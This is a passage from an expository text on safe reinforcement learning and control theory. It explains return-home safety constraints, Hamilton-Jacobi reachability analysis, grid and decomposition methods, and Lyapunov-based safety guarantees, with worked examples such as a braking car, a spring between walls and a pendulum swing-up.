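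Moldovan and Abbeel turn the list of clauses in a 3SAT problem into a route home with one stage per clause. At each stage the agent chooses one of three states, one for each term in the clause, and it can move on only if that term is true. The agent does not know which variables are true and considers every combination of truth values equally likely. It has some chance of getting home if and only if at least one combination satisfies every clause. A fast method for deciding whether a safe policy exists would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

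They avoid the problem by computing a lower bound on the probability of return. The agent plans with the average of its possible models but subtracts a correction for every uncertain step. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy whose lower bound is at least δ. Both are standard problems that a computer can solve efficiently. The resulting policy is safe if the belief is right, but the agent may reject other safe policies. In their grid experiments, the correction was about twice as large as necessary.

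### A rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, using satellite terrain data. They divided the area into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (measured as entropy) of its height map in 15,000 steps, and how long it needed to plan each step.

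| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so a rover under even the strictest of these requirements learned more than twice as much. Among the constrained rovers, the one with the loosest requirement learned the most, but its requirement allowed up to a 30% chance of being unable to return. No rover could be guaranteed to return on this terrain. A rover that planned with its average model and no correction did as badly as the unconstrained one, even when the required probability of being able to return was 0.98.

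### How returning differs from avoiding error states

The Mars rover's designer specified a home state instead of listing craters to avoid. The requirement to return home ruled out any trap that the rover's model could predict. This is useful when a designer can't foresee every way an agent might get stuck.

However, some error states do not prevent a return. A car that hits a pedestrian and drives home undamaged still satisfies a requirement to return. So does Hans and colleagues' turbine in the earlier example. If the agent keeps lowering the fuel, the humming peaks at about 29 and then dies away, after which the agent can restore any ordinary starting state. The equations do not model lasting damage, so the requirement would not rule out any action.

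An agent can also avoid every error state and still be unable to return. LaValle describes a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. It can stop and stay there forever without hitting anything, so it is trapped but not in an unrecoverable state. Whether this matters depends on the task. A delivery robot needs to be able to get back out, but a requirement to return would rule out launching a space probe that is never meant to come back.

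Designers can impose both demands. Moldovan and Abbeel's method also lets them limit the probability of leaving a predefined set of states, and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) allows only states that are themselves safe and from which the agent can return to a set already known to be safe.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, also used the idea of returning, but for simulated robots too complex for exact planning. Their agent learns one policy for the task and another for getting back to the start. If it estimates that the second policy could not undo an action, it blocks the action and switches to that policy, much as later safety filters do. In a task where a robot pushes a puck, this halved the number of manual resets, with the same final reward. Some resets were still needed because the return policy is also learned and makes mistakes early in training.

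Caution can't protect an agent that knows nothing about its environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and afterwards it can't go back. In the paper's solution, the agent can ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both shrink towards zero, assuming that what the agent learns from the mentor in one state also applies to similar states, along with some standard conditions.

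## How does reachability analysis find the states to avoid?

The designer writes down F, but someone still has to work out which other states are unrecoverable. For the gas turbine, this took only some arithmetic because the best policy was easy to see. In most systems, the best policy is less obvious and differs from state to state. Reachability analysis finds the policy and the unrecoverable states together by computing the safety value function V(x), which is the lowest value that l can reach from state x onwards under the best policy.

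If V is zero or more at a state, some policy keeps the system out of F forever from there. No policy can guarantee this from states where V is negative. These states make up the backward reachable tube, which contains the error states and all the unrecoverable ones.

### An equation for the worst moment

In a system that moves in steps and has no disturbance, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of V(next state) }.

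The lowest value of l from now on is the smaller of its current value, l(x), and the lowest value still to come, so the equation has an outer minimum. The agent can't change l(x), because it is already in state x. It can choose where to go next, so the equation takes the maximum over its actions.

An ordinary value function in reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) gives this difference as the reason reachability analysis and reinforcement learning are not immediately compatible.

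The altered equation that Hans and colleagues used to learn a backup policy for their turbine has the same form, but it uses the reward in place of l and takes an extra minimum over the possible next states to account for random transitions. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 3, l is 3.92, but V is about −32, because the humming climbs to about 29 even under the best policy.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer finds it by repetition. It starts with V₀ = l and uses each version of V to compute the next:

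Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of Vₖ(next state) }.

Vₖ(x) is the highest minimum of l that any policy can guarantee over the next k steps. Looking more steps ahead can lower this minimum but cannot raise it. The computer stops when a pass leaves all the values unchanged.

The starting point matters because the equation has false solutions. If V were −1,000 in every state, and l never went that low, both sides of the equation would equal −1,000. Starting from l and working downwards avoids these false solutions. Learning algorithms often start from arbitrary values, so they usually add a discount factor. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that discounting makes learning stable but changes the problem, so the learned function differs from the true V.

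### A car on a small grid

Suppose a car is x cells from a wall and moves towards it at v cells per step, where v is 0, 1, 2 or 3. After each step, the agent can raise the speed by one, lower it by one or leave it the same. The constraint function is l = x, which becomes negative if the car passes the wall's position.

The table shows V at a distance of 5 cells after each pass.

| Pass | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
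|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (V₀ = l) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

At speed 3, the car moves from distance 5 to distance 2 whatever the agent does, so the first pass gives the starting state a value of min{5, 2} = 2. The best action is to brake, which leaves the car at distance 2 with speed 2. That state has a value of 0 after the first pass and −1 after the second. The starting state's value therefore falls to 0 after the second pass and −1 after the third, and a fourth pass changes nothing.

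The car needs 0, 1, 3 or 6 cells to stop, depending on its speed. None of the 28 states with a distance from 0 to 6 is an error state, but V is negative in 10 of them.

### A game against the disturbance

With a disturbance, the equation needs one more minimum:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state) }.

The agent picks the action with the best worst case. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the method, describes this as a game between two players. The controller acts to keep the system out of F, and the disturbance acts to push it in. The disturbance can depend on the controller's present action but not on later ones.

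Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance react to the controller, although real wind doesn't react to a drone's controls. They do this because one of the possible disturbances will turn out to be the worst for whatever the controller did. A policy that keeps the drone safe against the worst disturbance every time will also keep it safe in ordinary wind. Fisac and colleagues assume that the controller and the disturbance affect the motion separately, in which case V is the same whichever moves first.

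In this kind of game, the system either enters F or stays out. The game's score is the lowest value the function l takes along the system's trajectory. The controller tries to make this score as high as possible, and the sign of the result shows whether it can keep the system out of F.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality

When time runs continuously, the step shrinks to a short interval Δt. Let V(x, t) be the lowest l that the controller can guarantee between time t and a final time T. During the interval the state moves by about f(x, u, d) × Δt, where u is the action and d is the disturbance. V then changes by about

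Δt × (∂V/∂t + ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d)).

Here ∂V/∂x lists the slopes of V, one for each state variable, and the dot means multiplying each slope by the speed of its variable and adding the results. Putting this into the discrete equation, subtracting V from both sides and letting Δt shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, which Fisac and colleagues use in this form:

min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) } = 0,

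with V(x, T) = l(x).

Despite its name, it is written as an equation. It requires both expressions in the braces to be zero or more and at least one to be zero.

The expression l − V is the constraint function's current value minus its value at the worst moment from now on. It can't be negative, because the present counts as one of those moments. Where it is zero, the present is the worst moment, so the system can keep l from falling below its current value.

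The longer expression is the rate at which V changes when both players play optimally. If the worst moment still lies ahead, this rate is zero because optimal play by the controller keeps the guaranteed minimum constant. A mistake by the controller lowers it. The final condition, V(x, T) = l(x), holds because there is no future to consider at time T.

V can have kinks where its slope does not exist, for instance where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. A "viscosity solution" is a broader kind of solution that allows such kinks and still picks out the true value function. Lee and colleagues prove that, for systems without a disturbance, the exact solution of their step-by-step version approaches this viscosity solution as the steps get smaller.

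### A braking car

The car from the small grid can now move smoothly. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres, v its speed towards the wall and a its maximum braking. Under full braking, the car stops after v/a seconds and covers v²/(2a) metres. Its lowest l is the distance that remains, so

V(x, v) = x − v²/(2a)

for a car moving towards the wall. If the car is standing still or moving away, V is simply x.

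This formula satisfies the inequality. The slope of V is 1 in the direction of x and −v/a in the direction of v. When the car brakes at a rate u, x changes at a rate of −v and v changes at a rate of −u, so V changes at a rate of

−v + (v/a) × u.

This is zero under full braking (u = a) and negative under weaker braking. The other expression, l − V, equals v²/(2a), which is never negative. V doesn't depend on t here because the car has unlimited time.

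At v = 10 m/s and a = 5 m/s², the car needs 100/10 = 10 metres to stop. If it is only 8 metres from the wall, l is 8 but V is −2, and the car will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even if it brakes at full strength immediately. At 12 metres V is 2, so the car is safe, but not for long unless it slows down. If it brakes at half strength from 10 m/s, V initially falls by 5 metres per second.

Suppose a disturbance, such as a wet patch, can reduce braking by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 throughout and needs 100/8 = 12.5 metres to stop. A car at 12 metres is now inside the backward reachable tube, although on a dry road it would stop with 2 metres to spare, so setting the bound on the disturbance too high makes the safe set smaller than necessary. If the bound is too low, the safety guarantee is false. For example, if the disturbance can reduce braking by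 2 m/s², the car needs 16.7 metres and may crash from 13 metres, a distance the analysis classifies as safe.

The edge of the tube is the path of a car that only just avoids the wall. Without the disturbance, we can trace this path by starting at the wall with zero speed and running full braking backwards in time. One second earlier the car was 2.5 metres away at 5 m/s, and two seconds earlier it was 10 metres away at 10 m/s. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) derive the conditions that such barely safe paths must satisfy in more complicated systems. For a race car with eight state variables, they trace many of these paths backwards and use the points on them to train a neural network to approximate V.

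### Finite and infinite horizons

With a finite horizon T, a value of zero or more means only that the system can avoid F until time T. Starting 8 metres away at 10 m/s, the braking car covers 7.5 metres in the first second, so V is 0.5 for a one-second horizon and the car appears safe. With a horizon of two seconds or more, V is −2.

To learn whether a system can stay safe forever, researchers lengthen the horizon until V stops changing. Fisac and colleagues note that, as long as a safe set exists, V stops depending on t inside that set as the horizon T grows. A system that drifts slowly towards an error state may need a long horizon, and a solver that stops too early will compute a safe set that is too large.

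### Why V marks the safe set

Once V has settled, ∂V/∂t is zero, and the inequality requires

max over u of min over d of ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) ≥ 0.

So in every state, the controller has an action that stops V from falling, whatever the disturbance does. If V starts at zero or more, the controller can keep it nonnegative, and since l is never below V, the system stays out of F. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form a controlled invariant set. It is the largest one that satisfies the constraints, because the disturbance can force the system into F from any state where V is negative.

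Fisac and colleagues prove that the same holds for any higher level. The braking car, for example, can keep V at 3 metres or more if it starts there, which is useful when the designer doesn't fully trust the model. The result also implies that the controller has to take the safest action only when V reaches zero, so safety filters allow any action while V is above zero.

Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found errors in the standard theorems about states where V is exactly zero. In one of their counterexamples, the system drifts steadily towards a single forbidden point. The controller can push it sideways at any speed up to 1, while the disturbance must push it sideways at exactly 1, in one direction or the other. By switching back and forth, the disturbance can make the miss arbitrarily narrow, so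 V is zero. But it can never hold the system exactly on course for the point, and the controller can always avoid hitting it.

The corrected theorem counts states where V = 0 as unsafe. It requires F to include its own boundary and the set of motions that the disturbance can cause to have no gaps, which rules out the counterexample. Hirsch and colleagues don't think the correction should worry practitioners, because the sign of V still shows whether a state is safe wherever V is nonzero, and a small margin in l handles the states where V = 0.

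### Forward and backward reachability

The tube comes from working backwards from F, whereas forward reachability starts from the system's current state and computes every state it could reach. Either direction can be used to check that a system is safe whatever its inputs do, but Mitchell proves in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that the direction matters when checking whether some action can keep the system safe.

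One of Mitchell's examples can be pictured as a boat on a river. The current carries it downstream at 1 metre per second, and it can steer sideways at up to 1 metre per second. It starts somewhere in the first 2 metres of the river, no more than 2 metres from the centre line. A barrier stretches from 5 to 7 metres downstream. The boat can steer round the barrier from every starting point if the barrier extends 2 metres to each side of the centre line. But if the barrier extends 4 metres, a boat that starts on the centre line 2 metres downstream can't avoid it, because the boat has only 3 seconds to move 4 metres sideways.

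The set of all places the boat could reach overlaps the barrier in both cases, because the boat might not steer at all, so the set doesn't show which barrier is avoidable. Narrowing it to places that no steering can rule out doesn't help. A place stays in the narrower set if, for each way of steering, at least one starting point leads there, and that starting point can differ from one way of steering to another. The backward tube treats each starting point separately, so it correctly shows which barrier is avoidable.

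The analysis should also compute a tube, which contains the states from which the system is in F at some moment up to the horizon, not only those from which it is in F at the final moment. The boat may pass through the barrier's position and out the other side before the final moment, and a check at that moment alone would miss the collision.

Trajectories that converge as time runs forwards spread apart when it runs backwards, so small numerical errors grow during backward computation. Mitchell concludes that backward methods are more likely to be numerically unstable in exactly the systems where forward simulation works best.

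### Solving for V on a grid

Few systems have a formula as simple as the braking car's. For the others, a solver divides the range of each state variable into evenly spaced points and stores V at every combination. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, use the standard procedure:

1. Set V equal to l at every grid point.
2. Estimate the slopes of V at each point from the values at neighbouring points.
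3. Use the slopes to find the best action and the worst disturbance, which together give the rate at which V changes.
4. Move a short step backwards in time and update V at every point.
5. Keep the old value wherever the new one is higher, so that a state from which the system can be forced into F stays in the tube.

The solver repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has covered the horizon. Each time step must be short enough that no effect travels more than about three-quarters of a grid spacing, so a finer grid also needs more time steps.

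The method works for nonlinear dynamics and for error states of any shape, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this the curse of dimensionality. The table assumes 100 points per variable and 4 bytes per stored value.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
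| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes |

The braking car has two variables, while a full model of a drone has about twelve, for its position, orientation and their rates of change. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that researchers had applied grid methods in practice to systems with at most six variables.

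Below that limit, faster hardware shortens these computations, which used to take minutes or hours. Engineers therefore did them once, before a robot started work, and stored the result. Weekly and Bayen's program runs on a single graphics card and solves a pursuit problem with three variables in 9 milliseconds, using 51 points per variable. At that speed, a robot could recompute its tube many times a second as the wind or the road surface changed.

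With four variables, the program takes 16 milliseconds at 31 points per variable and 220 milliseconds at 51. Six variables at 51 points each would require about 2,600 times as many grid points. At the same speed per point, one solution would take around ten minutes, and a single copy of V would take up 70 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of Weekly and Bayen's card. They state that their work doesn't change the exponential growth, and they recommend other methods above four variables.

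A grid also gives only an approximation of V. When Weekly and Bayen switched from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, up to 0.1% of the grid points in their four-variable problems changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. These points lie along the edge of the tube, and Weekly and Bayen advise treating that band as uncertain. The proof that V ≥ 0 is safe applies to the exact V, so a designer who uses a computed V needs a margin at least as large as the numerical error.

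### What no algorithm can decide

Some reachability questions could not be answered even by a computer with unlimited memory. A class of problems is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer to every problem in the class after a finite number of steps. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) calls a system decidable if a computer can find, in finitely many steps, all the states the system can reach from a starting condition.

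In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that reachability is undecidable even for some systems that look simple. These systems have three variables and move in a straight line at constant speed, changing direction only when they cross from one region into another. With suitably designed regions, such a system can simulate any computer program. The system's position encodes the program's memory, each trip through the regions carries out one instruction, and the system enters F exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a system enters F could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

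This rules out an exact method that works for all systems. Some systems, such as the braking car, can still be solved exactly, and over a finite horizon a grid can often approximate V as closely as memory allows. The difficulty arises when the horizon is infinite, because in general no algorithm can tell how long a finite horizon would be long enough.

### Checking one plan at a time

Grid methods require a lot of computation largely because they compute V for every state, including those the system will never visit. An agent that already has a plan can instead check only whether following that plan from its current state could lead to F. Forward reachability suits this check because the plan fixes the actions, leaving only the disturbance unknown.

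The forward reachable set at a given time contains every state the system could be in, for any permitted starting state and disturbance. If none of these sets overlaps F, the plan is safe until it ends. The check must also cover the time between the computer's actions, because a car keeps moving between them. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, uses forward sets in this way to check the actions of learning agents.

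Suppose the braking car is 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, with the disturbance that can remove up to 1 m/s² of braking. Its plan is to hold its speed for half a second and then brake fully. It travels 5 metres before braking and between 10 and 12.5 metres afterwards, so the plan is safe because the car stops between 2.5 and 5 metres from the wall. If the car waits a full second, it needs between 20 and 22.5 metres, and the agent must reject the plan. The car can still avoid the wall with a different plan, such as the first one.

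A safe plan also has to end in a state where the system can stay safe. For the braking car, that state is a standstill. For a car in traffic, Krasowski describes a set of states in which the car can always stop in time, even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can.

Forward methods scale better because they store a set as a simple shape instead of a grid. A box in six dimensions takes 12 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each variable. When Mitchell compared the two approaches in 2007, researchers had already computed forward sets for systems with hundreds of variables, while grid methods had not gone much beyond four. But the theory behind those forward methods often assumed linear dynamics. In a nonlinear system, the true set can bend into a shape that no box fits well, so the box has to include extra states. Because the box still contains the whole true set, checking a plan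 against it never passes an unsafe plan, though it can reject a safe one. The number of extra states tends to grow the further ahead the agent looks.

Another method avoids the grid but keeps the game against the disturbance. For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues describe how the Hopf formula turns finding V at a single state into an optimisation problem, which a computer can solve without knowing V anywhere else. In their review of recent work, Weekly and Bayen report extensions to nonlinear systems with many variables. These replace the system with a linear one, bound the difference between the two and treat that difference as part of the disturbance. Like the braking car's 12.5 metres, the answers are cautious because the disturbance includes errors that may never all occur together.

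### Splitting a system into parts

Decomposition replaces the single grid with several smaller ones, each covering some of the variables. With 100 points per variable, splitting ten variables into two groups of four and one group of two reduces the total from 10²⁰ grid points to about 200 million. The result is exact only if each group's motion can be described without the variables outside it, though groups may share some variables or actions. Bansal and colleagues report exact tubes for two drone models, one with six variables and one with ten, both too large for a single grid.

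If the groups depend on each other more closely, the designer can treat a variable from one group as a disturbance in another. For the braking car, brake temperature could be a third variable, with its own equation for how braking heats the brakes and how they cool. Treating the loss of braking as a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² leaves only two variables, but the analysis must then assume the hottest brakes at every moment, including the first. This can only make the tube larger, so the guarantee still holds, but the designer gives up some states that were safe.

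How far a system can be decomposed depends more on the system itself than on computing power. A drone near hover separates well because its motions along different axes barely affect each other. A robot arm is harder to separate because moving one joint changes the forces on all the others, and treating every such effect as a disturbance may leave no safe set. *HJ-Gauss* uses random sampling instead of a grid. Other researchers train neural networks to approximate V for the whole system at once. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) does this for test problems with up to 80 variables.

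## What does Lyapunov stability prove, and when does it keep a system out of error states?

Reachability analysis looks for the best policy in every state, which requires much more computation as the number of variables grows. Often the designer already has a policy and only needs to know how the system behaves under it. Lyapunov's method analyzes that behavior using a single function L(x) that decreases as the system moves. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, points out that this requirement is much weaker than that of optimal control, because an optimal value function has to satisfy an exact equation in every state, while a Lyapunov function only has to decrease, however slowly.

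Lyapunov developed the method to prove that a system settles. To use it to prove that the system also avoids error states, the designer has to check one more condition.

### Stability and the region of attraction

A pendulum that hangs straight down stays there unless something disturbs it. Engineers call such a state an equilibrium. The upright position is also an equilibrium, but the slightest push makes the pendulum fall from it.

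An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that a system that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if systems that start nearby also converge to it. The hanging position of a frictionless pendulum is stable but not asymptotically stable, because after a small push the pendulum keeps swinging forever, while friction would make the position asymptotically stable.

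The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. In one of Tedrake's examples, a single state variable x changes at the rate x′ = −x + x³. Between −1 and 1, the linear term is larger in magnitude, so x moves towards 0. Below −1 or above 1, the cubic term is larger, so x moves away from 0 without bound. The region of attraction of 0 is therefore −1 < x < 1. For a controlled system, the region depends on the policy, because the dynamics f include the policy's actions.

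None of these definitions involves F, so a region of attraction may contain error states, and a system may pass through them as it converges.

### Lyapunov's condition

A Lyapunov function L is zero at the equilibrium and positive in every other state around it. As the system moves, L changes at the rate

L′ = ∂L/∂x · f(x).

The sign and size of L′ determine how much L proves.

| Condition around the equilibrium | Conclusion |
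|---|---|
| L′ ≤ 0 | The equilibrium is stable |
| L′ < 0 except at the equilibrium | The equilibrium is asymptotically stable |
| L′ ≤ −αL for some α > 0 | L shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt) |

Proving convergence from every possible state also requires L to grow without limit in all directions. Otherwise the system could drift to infinity while L kept falling.

The states where L is below some number c form a level set. If L never rises anywhere in this set, a system that starts inside can't leave. Suppose L starts at a, which is less than c. To get out, the system would have to reach a first moment when L equals c. Until then it is in the level set, where L never rises, so L stays at or below a and can't reach c.

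If the level set is also bounded and L falls in every state except the equilibrium, the system converges to the equilibrium from anywhere in the set, so the whole set lies in the region of attraction.

The same proof covers error states if the level set doesn't contain any, because a system that starts inside the set never leaves it and so never enters F. As long as L does not rise as the system moves, the designer can enlarge the level set by raising c to just below the lowest value that L takes in any error state.

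### A spring between two walls

Suppose a weight on a spring has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and moves according to

x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂.

The spring pulls the weight towards the centre, and friction slows it down. There is a wall on each side at a distance of 1, and touching a wall counts as an error, so the error states are those with |x₁| ≥ 1. A suitable Lyapunov function is

L = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂².

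This equals 1.25x₁² + (x₂ + x₁/2)², so it is positive everywhere except at the centre with zero velocity. Its rate of change is

L′ = (3x₁ + x₂) × x₂ + (x₁ + 2x₂) × (−x₁ − x₂) = −x₁² − x₂².

L therefore falls at the rate x₁² + x₂², and the weight comes to rest at the centre from any starting state. The region of attraction is the whole plane, including every error state.

The rewritten form of L is more useful for the walls. Where |x₁| is 1 or more, L is at least 1.25, and it equals 1.25 only at (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5). So the region where L is below 1.25 contains no error state, and every start inside it is certified as safe. The table compares three starts.

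| Start (x₁, x₂) | L at the start | Certified by L? | Greatest distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, 0.9) | 1.215 | Yes | 0.9 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 2.835 | No | 1.15 |
| (0.95, 0) | 1.354 | No | 0.95 |

At (−0.9, 0.9) the weight is close to the left wall but moving away from it, while at (0.9, 0.9) it is equally close to the right wall and moving towards it. From (0.9, 0.9), it reaches the wall's position after about 0.13 seconds. A real weight would hit the wall there, but the equations leave the wall out, so in them the weight continues to 1.15 before it turns back and settles at the centre. L falls the whole time, from 2.84 at the start to 1.99 at the turning point. So a system can be asymptotically stable from every state and still enter an error state.

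The start at (0.95, 0) is safe, but L doesn't certify it. A different function does. The energy of the weight,

E = ½x₁² + ½x₂²,

changes at the rate −x₂², so it never rises, and it is at least 0.5 in every error state. At (0.95, 0) it is 0.45, which certifies that start. At (−0.9, 0.9) it is 0.81, so here the energy fails and L succeeds. The designer can use both functions and accept any start that either one certifies.

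Energy is less convenient for proving that the weight settles, because E′ is zero whenever the weight is momentarily still. LaSalle's theorem still shows that the system converges to the states where it can remain while E′ stays zero. A weight that is still but away from the centre starts moving again at once, so the centre is the only such state. Tedrake uses the same argument to prove that a pendulum with friction comes to rest.

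### Safe without settling

Without friction, the weight's velocity changes at the rate x₂′ = −x₁ and its energy is constant. Starting from (0.5, 0), it swings between −0.5 and 0.5 forever without touching a wall or settling.

A disturbance can have a similar effect. Tedrake adds one to his earlier example, so that x′ = −x + x³ + d, where d is unknown but lies between −¼ and ¼. The equilibrium now moves with d, so x is not guaranteed to settle at 0. But with L = ½x², the rate L′ is negative at |x| = 0.82 for every permitted d. If x starts between −0.82 and 0.82, it therefore stays there and can't reach error states beyond, say, 0.9. The same function can't guarantee that x stays within 0.25 of zero, because at that distance a disturbance of ¼ can push it outwards. For many machines the wider guarantee is enough. Tedrake's example is a drone that may hover at a slight tilt as long as it never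 flips over.

### Giving the agent only downhill actions

These proofs assume a fixed policy. A learning agent keeps changing its policy and also tries random actions, so a proof about its current policy may not hold later. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by designing the actions instead of the policy. If every available action lowers L, the proof holds whichever one the agent picks.

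Let T be a set of target states and let L be positive everywhere outside T. Suppose every permitted action either takes the system into T or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ. Then the system enters T within

⌈L/Δ⌉ steps,

where L is the value at the start and the brackets mean rounding up. With L = 2 and Δ = 0.3, for example, it arrives within 7 steps. To prove this, suppose it hasn't arrived after that many steps. Each step lowered L by at least Δ, so L is now zero or less. But L is positive outside T, which is a contradiction.

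The proof makes no assumption about how the agent learns or how well. It also shows that L never exceeds its starting value on the way. If L is higher than this starting value in every error state, the agent avoids the error set F even while it explores.

In a random system, there may be no action that always lowers L. Perkins and Barto prove a weaker result: if L has a maximum and at every step there is at least some fixed probability that it falls by Δ, the system eventually reaches T with probability 1. The proof relies on enough of these drops happening in a row, so its bound on the time can be very loose. If five drops are needed and each has a probability of 0.1, the chance of five in a row is 1 in 100,000. L may also rise between drops, so this result does not guarantee that the system stays out of error states.

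### Swinging up a pendulum

Perkins and Barto tested the idea on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to standing upright. The motor's maximum torque was 0.225 and gravity's was 1, so the agent had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. In their units, the pendulum has an energy of 0 when hanging and 2 when upright. They set L = 2 − energy. Once the energy reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum coasts to the top.

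They designed two actions that always add energy by pushing in the direction of motion, one at full strength and one at half. Both push more weakly near positions where the torque would balance gravity. Each action lasts one second. Other agents could also apply a constant torque in either direction, which may add or remove energy. Every agent learned in 25 separate runs of 20,000 trials, with a test after each trial.

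| Available actions | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Average time, first 10 tests | Average time, last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Energy-raising and constant torque | 96% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torque only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque and a balancing controller, no coasting | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

Only the agent whose actions all raised energy reached the goal in every trial, taking at most 35.2 seconds. Each of the other agents had tests that hit the 900-step limit. The agent in the second row had the same two safe actions available, so the guarantee depended on removing the other actions, not just on offering good ones.

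The restriction also made the trained agent the slowest of the four. It took 12% longer than the fastest. The pendulum gains energy slowly when it is barely moving, as happens each time it changes direction. A faster policy briefly pushes against the motion to turn the pendulum round quickly, but this momentarily lowers the energy, which the restricted agent could not do. The restricted agent was still faster than the simple rule of always pushing at full strength, which took 24.8 seconds.

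These results are stronger evidence about reaching the goal than about avoiding error states. The only safety requirement was that the energy never exceed 2, since too much energy could damage the equipment. The agents in the first three rows met it because the motor stopped adding energy when the energy reached 2. The energy function would not have kept the pendulum from hitting a wall beside it, because the energy can be the same on either side of the wall.

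### Lyapunov functions for expected cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to constrained Markov decision processes, in which the expected total cost must stay within a budget. Their L(x) is an upper limit on the cost that the agent may expect from state x until the end of the episode. It is zero where the episode ends and no more than the budget at the start. In every state, the policy must satisfy

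c(x) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(x),

where c(x) is the cost of being in x. This is a Bellman condition, meaning that it links the value of a function in one state to its values in the next.

Any policy that satisfies the condition stays within the budget. L at the start is at least the first cost plus the expected L of the second state. L at the second state is likewise at least the second cost plus the expected L of the third, and so on until L is zero. The expected total cost is therefore no more than L at the start.

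The condition turns a budget for a whole episode into a rule for each state. Suppose the agent is in a state with no cost and L = 2. One action leads to a state with L = 1, and a more rewarding one leads to a state with L = 4. The agent may choose the second with probability up to one third, because the expected value of L at the next state is then ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2.

To construct L, the designer needs a baseline policy that meets the budget. If the baseline has an expected cost of 2 and the budget is 5, it leaves 3 unused. One option Chow and colleagues describe is to spread this evenly over the episode. If an episode lasts 60 steps on average, each step gets an allowance of 3/60 = 0.05, and L is the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.05 for every expected remaining step. The agent then looks for the best policy that satisfies the condition, makes it the new baseline and recalculates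 L. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence meets the budget and performs at least as well as the one before. They also prove that the best policy within the budget also satisfies the condition if the baseline is close enough to it, though they admit this closeness is hard to verify.

They tested this on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, where the agent had to reach a destination and each step on an obstacle counted as 1 toward a budget. With a known model and a budget of 5, their method stayed within the budget and performed well at every obstacle density, from none to half the cells. Four more cautious methods also stayed within the budget but hardly improved on the baseline. The usual method, which adjusts a penalty during training, was close to optimal when obstacles were sparse but began to exceed the budget as they became denser.

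When the agents learned without a model, Chow and colleagues deliberately started them with a random baseline. The proof does not apply until the agent has found a policy within the budget. After that, all later policies in these experiments stayed within the budget, even though neural networks only approximated L.

The budget still limits an expected cost, but Chow and colleagues show in an appendix how to limit the probability of an error instead. They add a state variable that records whether the agent has already entered F, and assign a cost of 1 only to the first entry. Geibel and Wysotzki had achieved the same by ending the episode at the first error, whereas the extra variable allows the episode to continue.

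### Growing a set of low-risk states

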